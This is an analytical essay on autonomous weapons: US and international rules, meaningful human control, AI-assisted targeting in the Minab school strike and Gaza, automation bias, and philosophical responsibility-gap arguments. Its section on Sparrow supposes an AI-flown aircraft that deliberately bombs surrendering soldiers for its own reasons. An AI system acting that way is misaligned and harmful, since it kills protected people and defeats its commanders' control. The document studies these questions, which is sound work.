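Suppose the radar-hunting drone is allowed to search a 20-by-20-kilometre area for two hours and attack once. Its warhead can kill or injure people within 50 metres.

| | Open sea | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A warship's fire-control radar | The same type of radar on a lorry |
| Civilians within 50 metres | None | About 40, at 5,000 people per square kilometre |
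| What may change in two hours | A fishing boat enters the area but keeps away from the warship | The lorry parks beside a school |
| What the drone can detect of this | Nothing | Nothing |

In both places the target is military and the match is correct, so the drone passes the test of distinction. The two cases differ on proportionality. At sea, the commander can judge before launch that any strike within the limits would harm few civilians or none. In the town, the same limits allow a strike on an empty car park at night or outside a full school, and she cannot make a single judgement that covers both. Launching the drone there would be unlawful even if it happened to hit the empty car park, because she had no adequate basis for expecting that.

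Using the drone over open water isn't always lawful. If its target profile is loose enough to match the navigation radar on merchant ships, it could sink a ferry. Using it in the town could be lawful if the commander confined it to one evacuated industrial block for ten minutes while another aircraft's camera watched the streets. But she would then know almost exactly what it would hit, and the drone would have very little choice left.

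### US Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on these weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The policy dates from November 2012, and the January 2023 version was still current in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgement when they plan an operation, so the directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike.

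Its definitions depend on who picks the particular target. A weapon is *semi-autonomous* if an operator picks a particular tank or formation of tanks and the weapon homes in on it. It is *autonomous* if the operator only names a model of tank and the weapon finds one, even if a human is watching and can override it. By this test, a drone in Ukraine that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous, and the radar-hunting drone is autonomous.

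A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Medical machines have similar hand-over rules.

Most new autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development. Before the weapon goes into use, the acquisition chief takes the research chief's place, and all three must agree again. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review:

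- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft against incoming equipment, such as missiles, while an operator supervises;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for supervised defence makes sense because a ship's crew under attack by a dozen missiles has no time for approvals, and mistakes are less likely when the targets are fast objects flying straight at the ship. None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that attacks people, so such a weapon would need the full review, though it could still pass. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

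The directive also requires a new review if the software, targets or intended surroundings change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. An approval for use at sea would probably not cover the drone's use in towns. This is a good rule, because safety depends on both the weapon and where it is used. But nobody outside the department takes part in the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but doesn't put a figure on "acceptable".

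On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline passed on September 3, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. In a letter a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defense secretary how he would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was calmer about the memorandum and told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change".

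Pentagon policy may be moving from prior approval to supervision. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In the new text, the Pentagon foresees systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present.

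### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants firmer rules than the Pentagon's. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC proposes a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly, and to restrict the rest. In a working paper from August, the ICRC (2026) recommends that the remaining weapons attack only *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks and warships. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and a target profile can't show whether they are.

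The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the three duties, because a commander who can't foresee a weapon's effects can't judge whether they would be lawful. The ban would most clearly cover a weapon that kept learning new targets after launch. It is harder to decide how unpredictable a weapon must be to be banned, since the effects of every weapon are somewhat uncertain.

The practical argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a person's legal protection depends on facts that sensors detect poorly. A man with a rifle may be a soldier or a farmer guarding his sheep, and a soldier lying on the ground may be taking aim or bleeding to death. The moral argument is that an algorithm should never determine who dies. In KIOS's *Killer robots*, an NPR report, Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that letting an algorithm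 do so crosses a "moral red line" and that better technology can't solve this problem.

Better technology would weaken the practical argument. If a machine one day recognised surrender more reliably than frightened 19-year-old soldiers do, that argument would favour using the machine. The moral argument would still apply, but it has a problem too, because the ICRC's proposal would allow a machine to attack a tank with four people inside. One reply is that soldiers can avoid being targeted by leaving the tank, but not if the machine targets human shapes.

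The practical argument seems strong enough to justify the ban for now. The ban also hampers defenders less than it would in missile defence, because people on foot usually move slowly enough for a human to check the image before a weapon fires.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners often sum up their demands as *meaningful human control*, a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. It means that humans must keep enough influence over a machine's use of force to be responsible for it. Having a human press the button each time isn't enough. The Patriot crew in 2003 did press it, but they relied on a wrong classification and thought for only a minute.

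In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" more exactly by proposing two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one human who helped design or use it, and who understands both what it can do and that they may have to answer for its actions.

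The radar-hunting drone shows how the conditions work. Its commander has a reason to destroy the radar and a reason not to kill civilians, but the drone responds only to the first. At sea, the limits on its area protect civilians, so the drone and its limits together track both reasons. In the town they don't, because the drone would dive the same way whether the street was empty or full. Tracing fails if the maker's engineers know that the profile sometimes matches merchant ships but never tell the commander, and if nobody who knows the weapon also knows where she is sending it.

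Neither condition requires a human to approve each strike. This makes the account more useful than simply requiring someone to press a button, but also harder to turn into law. The conditions come in degrees, and the philosophers give no threshold that an inspector could check. Whether someone can still be blamed when control fails is a separate dispute.

US officials have long preferred the word "judgment" to "control", arguing that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its strikes by reflex. That is a fair criticism, and the Patriot case supports it. But judgment without control isn't enough either, since a commander may judge wisely and still have no way to stop the weapon an hour later.

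### What the expert group agreed

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of governmental experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on September 4, 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether it would be binding.

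The group agreed on a definition after years of failing to do so. According to a United Nations transcript, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained on the day of adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the system selects. The definition covers systems that select within a class. The Pentagon's directive draws practically the same line.

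The most detailed public text is an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It would prohibit using these weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also asks states to:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission settings, including by learning, without human intervention;
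- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

A commander would need nearly the same limits for the radar-hunting drone. But the draft says states "should" take these measures, which is weaker than its wording for the prohibitions.

The final version is weaker. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. France listed omissions, including reviews of modified systems and restrictions on a system's ability to change its mission settings. The lack of those restrictions matters a great deal, because a commander's limits do little if the machine can change them.

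States also disagree about whether human control is already a legal duty, which would bind them now, or would be a new one, binding only those that accept it. At one stage the drafters moved human judgement and control from the section on existing law to the one specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. When Turkey accepted the final text, it stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon.

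### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with these elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

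The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, as KIOS reports.

The reluctant states gave several reasons at the September meetings:

- Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce the harm war does to civilians, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.
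- The United States wanted more time to work out how the existing rules apply and when states should review modified systems. It suggested that states exchange information about their practice voluntarily.
- India warned against stigmatising new technology or holding back legitimate research, and said that states face different security conditions.
- Turkey didn't want to share source code or training data. It also hasn't joined the 1977 protocol that sets out many of the law-of-war duties, and didn't want this text to bring them in by another route.

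Any state that expects to fight also has to worry that its enemy may ignore the treaty, and that inspectors can't verify software limits the way they count missiles, since an update can remove the limits overnight.

Russia is right that existing law applies, and the radar-hunting drone in the town would already be unlawful under it. But that law doesn't specify how large an area a weapon may search or for how long, and if each state chooses its own form of control, each also judges whether that control is adequate. The claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians is plausible for an accurate weapon that aborts when the target is uncertain, but this doesn't explain why unpredictable weapons should stay legal. Russia also sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions, but members of the same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely.

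The strongest of these objections is that compliance is hard to verify. It counts most against rules on software settings and much less against a ban on weapons built to attack people, because inspectors and journalists can at least examine wreckage and victims.

On November 21, the delegates announced a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and will then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

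The compromise goes further than the old mandate because the group must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But any state that objected this time can object again in 2028.

Supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and India warned against splitting the work between forums. Willing states have gone ahead without the major powers before. They wrote the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions outside the convention, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Those treaties still led many other countries to destroy their stocks. But members are more likely to leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

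## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting

An autonomous weapon finds its own target after a commander launches it. Targeting software instead proposes targets, and a human formally decides whether to attack them. This prior approval protects people only if the person giving it has the time and information to say no. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say the building was listed as a military facility when it went through a process of this kind.

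### How Maven turns data into a target

The main US system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to Air Force Times, it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and drafts plans of attack. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets and help rank them, and that language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

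How much the software contributes depends on the target. If a missile launcher moved overnight, somebody has to find it in fresh data, and software can do much of the searching. A fixed site such as a naval base usually comes from a list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. It then goes through roughly four stages:

1. Intelligence analysts record what the building is and who uses it.
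2. Maven brings up the record alongside many others, and helps planners rank the sites and choose weapons.
3. Imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers review the proposal. Reviewers normally look again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and if something seems odd they can have software compare new satellite images with old ones.
4. A commander approves the strike, and a crew fires at the coordinates.

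Humans carry out every stage except the second, but that stage affects the later ones because reviewers see the sites that the software helped rank and the evidence it retrieved. Brianna Rosen, a former adviser to the US National Security Council, says in Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران* that machines now influence decisions before those decisions reach the official who makes them.

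Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg account of the investigation, reports that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes before the attack on Iran. Planners seem to have used the time saved mainly to strike more sites rather than to check each one more carefully. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

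### The morning of the strike

The school stood inside the walled compound of a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base. The Guard is Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the rest of the compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Boys had lessons on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school.

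Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning. When the news reached Minab, school staff phoned parents to collect their children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). Many children were still waiting for their parents when the missiles hit. A teacher who survived said the first hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

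Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, but in April the local prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child.

### Evidence and anonymous accounts

The United States hasn't formally accepted responsibility. It has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, and in late June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." The evidence against that is strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the base beside the school that day. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school. It concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and wasn't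 hit by a stray missile, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation into the strike in March and promised to share the truth "when we have it", as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. By November 26 the Pentagon still hadn't published any findings. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

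Names, images and video support the account of the deaths and of the school's separation from the base. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who wouldn't give their names. They make four main claims:

- Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2026) recounts from the New York Times.
- An analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.
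- Senior officers ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag information that was out of date.

The claim about outdated data has the most support, because several news organisations reported it and the satellite images are consistent with it. An official also told AP about the analyst. The other two claims come from fewer people, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own office.

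The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, planners had a recent reason to strike as well as an old record, and checking the record's age would have fixed only part of the problem.

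What part Claude played in the strike, if any, is unknown. In March, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Claude partly powered the US version of Maven. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in this strike, according to The Next Web. A summary by Claude could have matched the file and still described the school as a military building.

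### Who could have prevented it

The Defense Intelligence Agency was best placed to correct the old data. If the reports are right, the analyst who spotted the school did the job properly, and the fault lies with the managers who kept the analyst's notes separate from the database that planners used. The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. Hegseth's cuts stopped the office's work on updating it.

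Nothing published suggests that Maven mistook a school for a barracks. The building was already recorded as a Revolutionary Guard site. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this error, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. In March the New York Times reported preliminary findings that AI tools were "unlikely" to be the main reason nobody had rechecked the data, according to Torre News' *Probe finds US fault in deadly Iran school strike*. This is compatible with the later reports of overreliance on Maven, because software can contribute to a mistake without being its main cause.

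Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. This is convincing about the data but less so as a complete answer, because Palantir has staff inside Central Command's headquarters and could have learned what users wrongly expected of Maven. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company added a function after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Palantir could perhaps have added it earlier, but its customer also had reason to ask for it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them.

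Central Command was responsible for the last check. Its civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the Minab site. These teams help commanders confirm that a target is military, find out how many civilians are nearby and choose smaller weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). Their review wasn't mandatory, and officials aren't sure it would have caught the mistake.

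If checking each of 1,000 targets with a new satellite image and an internet search took one person an hour, Central Command would have needed about 21 people working at any moment, or 63 in three shifts, to finish in 48 hours. Central Command was large enough to check the targets properly, but one person working without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each.

People higher up were responsible for the hurry. The administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But unlike the Patriot crew with an aircraft coming towards them, the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. If they couldn't check 1,000 targets by February 28, they could have struck fewer or started later.

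The UN mission concluded that the failure to verify the target was worse than negligence. It found that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. This finding concerns the duties of distinction and precaution, which still apply when software has prepared the target file.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises a different problem, because the software itself reportedly picked out people. Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *"Lavender"*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a system of the same name that used surveillance data to score nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects, though the number depended on how high a score the army required.

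Early in the war, according to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding them about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. The check would remove the women among them but none of the men, such as a police officer or a man given a militant's old phone.

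In a reply to the Guardian, the Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the system. The army's and the officers' accounts of the checks could both be true, because the army can require independent checks without giving analysts enough time to do them.

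In Minab, the software apparently passed on a mistake that humans had left in a database, whereas Lavender, if the officers are right, produced new mistakes by inferring from someone's contacts or movements that he was a militant. Whoever built Lavender and set the required score would therefore be more responsible for its errors than Palantir is for the one in Minab. The army that chose to act on a list it believed to be 10% wrong would be the most responsible.

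### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its output without enough checking, and to assume all is well when it raises no alarm. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by giving students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it noticed 97%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and they knew the instruments were always right.

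Students in a simulator have little at stake, but experts make similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
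| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but when the machine's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. A person's check is therefore much less reliable than their unaided judgement, at least when they see the machine's answer first.

What reportedly happened at Minab resembles the students' first kind of error. Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about old information, and may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Telling reviewers to be careful probably wouldn't fix this. A better rule would have them judge a site from recent images before they see how the software ranks it. But that takes time, and the philosopher Joseph Chapa points out in the same Arabic account that armies buy these systems to speed up decisions, while checking the results slows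 them down.

In another case from 2026, the machine's output was itself wrong. CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had led the United States to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Wattan News Agency, officials discovered the error only after forces had begun moving to compel an inspection of the ship. One source thought the error had nearly started a war.

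### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, even if he or she had little control, which protects the system and the people behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it look closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still went to the operators.

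The crew who launched the missiles were the people closest to the harm in the Minab strike. They fired at coordinates that others had approved, and they presumably had no way to see the school. Blaming them would be a clear example of a moral crumple zone, but nobody seems to have done so.

The reviewers at Central Command are more likely to end up in that position. They had the formal power to reject the target, but their information was wrong and they were under pressure to finish quickly. If the Pentagon's report concludes only that they trusted Maven too much, it will fit Elish's description well. It would leave out the agency that kept the old record, the leaders who cut the civilian-harm teams and the order that set the pace.

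In other respects Minab doesn't fit. Much of the early public blame went to AI rather than to the nearest human, which can protect commanders just as well, because software can't be punished or asked to explain itself. Applying the idea to everyone who worked with the system would also excuse too much. If CNN's sources are right, some senior officers received repeated warnings that the intelligence was old and went ahead without checking it. Those officers would have had real control over what happened, and any blame they receive would be for their own decisions.

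## The argument that no one can answer for a machine's killing

Many people could answer for the Minab strike, but some philosophers argue that nobody could answer for killings by a more independent machine. If a weapon chose its own target for its own reasons, its makers and its commander could fairly deny that the deaths were their doing, and putting the weapon on trial would be pointless. On this argument, armies should not use such weapons even if the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

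### Machines that learn

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), though most of the machines he discusses are harmless. He starts from the everyday rule that responsibility goes with control. Users have control over a device because they learn from its instructions what it will do. Someone who burns down the house with an ordinary candle therefore answers for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker does.

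A machine that keeps learning in use doesn't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a toy robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. The parents didn't tell it to gallop, and the maker didn't program it to. Nothing was broken either, since the dog learns by trial and error and will make some mistakes. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the parents or the maker responsible, because neither had enough control. He also thinks people won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't manage tasks like exploring planets or running 16 lifts in a 90-storey tower. That will leave a growing number of harms that nobody answers for.

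The dog is a poor example for his case. Its maker, like the maker of a surgical robot, could foresee the kind of accident, if not the particular movement, and capping the dog's speed would have made a collision much less dangerous. Matthias considers the reply that makers can at least predict how often a machine will go wrong, but he rejects it because a percentage doesn't rule out any particular error. That sets the standard too high. A drug company can't predict which patients will react badly, yet regulators expect it to find out roughly how many will.

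His argument is also strongest for machines that go on learning after the sale. Makers of neural networks usually train them and then freeze them, so they can test the version they sell. A frozen network can still surprise its maker in a new situation, but the network itself doesn't change.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the worry to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or misread its orders. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge instead, and argues as follows:

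1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't answer for them, because they could neither predict nor control the machine's choice.
3. The commander can't, because the machine chose the target and her orders didn't determine its choice.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

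Sparrow's argument is about machines that form and revise something like their own beliefs and goals, a narrower group than its title suggests. He says that "fire and forget" weapons, which find their own way to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The radar-hunting drones and ship-defence guns in use today probably fall outside the argument too.

Sparrow says that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that jamming and the speed of combat will push armies to drop the requirement. Even a human who approves an attack may depend on a machine's judgement of who is an enemy. He was thinking of fighter pilots whose displays mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and software that prepares target files raises the same question.

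### Must someone answer for every death?

Sparrow gives two kinds of reason for his opening premise. The first is respect, because killing people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who decided and why. The second is practical, because the laws of war would lose much of their force if no one could be prosecuted. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that routinely cause such deaths.

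The argument is harder to defend if the weapon also saves lives. Suppose soldiers would unlawfully kill 20 civilians during a campaign, and machines would kill five, with nobody to blame for those five deaths. An army that insisted on using soldiers would be letting 15 more people die so that courts had someone to convict, which would be very hard to justify to those 15. Punishing wrongs matters largely because people have a right not to suffer them, so it would be odd to accept more wrongs so that someone can be punished for them.

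Sparrow's practical reason is a partial reply. Generals who can't be prosecuted may test their machines less carefully, so the number of deaths may rise above five. That seems right, but the premise then depends on how armies behave. The need for someone to answer for a killing is a strong reason against a weapon, but saving enough lives could outweigh it.

### The programmers

Sparrow excuses careful programmers for two reasons. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army takes on that risk by using it. And a machine that learns may act on things its programmers never taught it. He compares the programmers to parents, who don't answer for what their children do after leaving home.

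The warning works only as far as it is informative. "May attack wrong targets" gives a commander almost nothing to act on, but "mistakes 1% of tractors for tanks" lets her work out where not to use the weapon. The comparison with parents is weaker still, because a weapon's makers design it, rehearse it in simulated battles and sell it to an army, and parents do nothing comparable with their children.

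Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, offers a better comparison by likening AI designers to people who breed and train police dogs. A trainer must prepare the dog for its particular job, make sure the handler can control it, and tell the handler about any dangers. A trainer who does none of this answers for the bites, even though the dog decided whom to bite. Köhler adds that AI designers have more influence over their product than trainers have over a dog, so designers have stricter duties.

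None of this applies to a maker who did everything properly. For that case, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) separates answering for a harm from deserving blame for it, as Baum and colleagues do, whereas Sparrow conflates the two.

Porter holds that responsibility follows the decision to delegate. The person who hands the task to the machine, the officials who approved the machine for such tasks, and the engineers who set the bounds of its behaviour all share in that decision. The machine acts on their behalf and with their authority, so its results are as attributable to them as if they had acted themselves, even if they had no control at the time and couldn't have foreseen the harm. They escape blame only if they took reasonable care, considered whether the risk fell fairly on the people exposed to it, and had a purpose good enough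 to justify imposing it.

In one of Porter's examples, a missile with learning software destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory. The debris blocks and poisons the only clean water supply of a village below, endangering a hundred people. Porter holds that the commanders, the approving officials and the engineers all owe the villagers an answer. Whether they also deserve blame depends on how important it was to destroy the factory and whether anyone had considered the people living downhill.

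Her standard for escaping blame looks too strict in civilian life. Under it, a woman who takes a self-driving car to the supermarket merely for convenience would be to blame if the car injured a child. If the car drives better than she does, it is hard to see what she did wrong. The standard suits war better, because the people at risk there gain nothing from the machine and never agreed to it.

On Porter's account, someone must answer to the dead soldiers' families, which is much of what Sparrow's first premise requires. If everyone who delegated was careful and had good reasons, someone is still responsible, but there may be no one to blame.

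### The commander

A natural reply to Sparrow is that the commander took a risk when she launched an unpredictable weapon, so she should answer for the harm it does. He has already conceded most of this. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who ordered the fire answers for the people they kill. Sparrow would treat the commander of a merely unpredictable machine the same way. In his view, she has an excuse here because the machine really chooses, and its choice comes between her order and the deaths.

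Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, denies that the machine's choice is independent enough to leave no one responsible. He describes an adult who robs a bank with a child. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but the adult is responsible because he started it, supervises it and would step in if it went wrong. A military robot likewise pursues goals that officers set. The officers stop using it if they are dissatisfied, and engineers update it to suit them. Nyholm concludes that the real question is which of these people is most responsible. He would decide this by asking who can stop the robot, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands roughly how it works.

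He allows that there could be a gap if a robot appeared out of thin air and joined a battle, or if people completely lost control of one. The second exception matters more than he suggests, because officers can't stop a jammed drone once it is out of contact, and withdrawing that model later won't help the people it attacks in the meantime. If humans are responsible because they supervise the machine, that supervision is weakest in the cases Sparrow's argument starts from.

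Köhler also objects that Nyholm's machines aren't partners. Two people who go for a walk together share an intention to walk together, which two strangers walking side by side do not. A self-driving car can take its owner home without intending anything about the two of them. Köhler therefore treats machines as instruments, including those that, like a police dog, make choices. This seems the better account because it keeps the handler responsible without treating the dog as a colleague. It also holds her responsible when she can't call the dog back, because she answers for deciding to release it.

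Sparrow could reply that a dog doesn't weigh the burden of guarding prisoners. But the more his machine resembles a person who decides for reasons, the odder it is to say that the machine itself isn't responsible. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a 2018 paper, argues that there is no responsibility gap, because a weapon can't make genuine decisions and yet bear no responsibility for them. Either it is a responsible agent, or its "decisions" are really those of the many people who built its rules into it, much as a government office's decisions are.

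Sparrow's best defence is a comparison with child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices that the officer who sent him doesn't control, but he is too young to answer for them. So something can be more than a tool without being a responsible person, and Sparrow expects this to be true of machines for the foreseeable future.

The comparison shows that such a middle ground exists, but the adults are still responsible. Using children under 15 to fight is itself a war crime. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of it, without having to decide who controlled each child's shots. If using Sparrow's weapon is wrong, as he concludes, whoever orders its use does wrong and can answer for that.

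Someone who answers for the launch may also answer for the massacre, though he could say that the two are separate. A driver too drunk to steer has no control when he hits someone, but he answers for the death as well as the drinking because he knew while sober that drunk drivers can kill people. The commander likewise answers for the massacre if she knew that such machines sometimes attack people who are surrendering. If she had no reason to suspect it, she is more like a driver whose drink somebody spiked.

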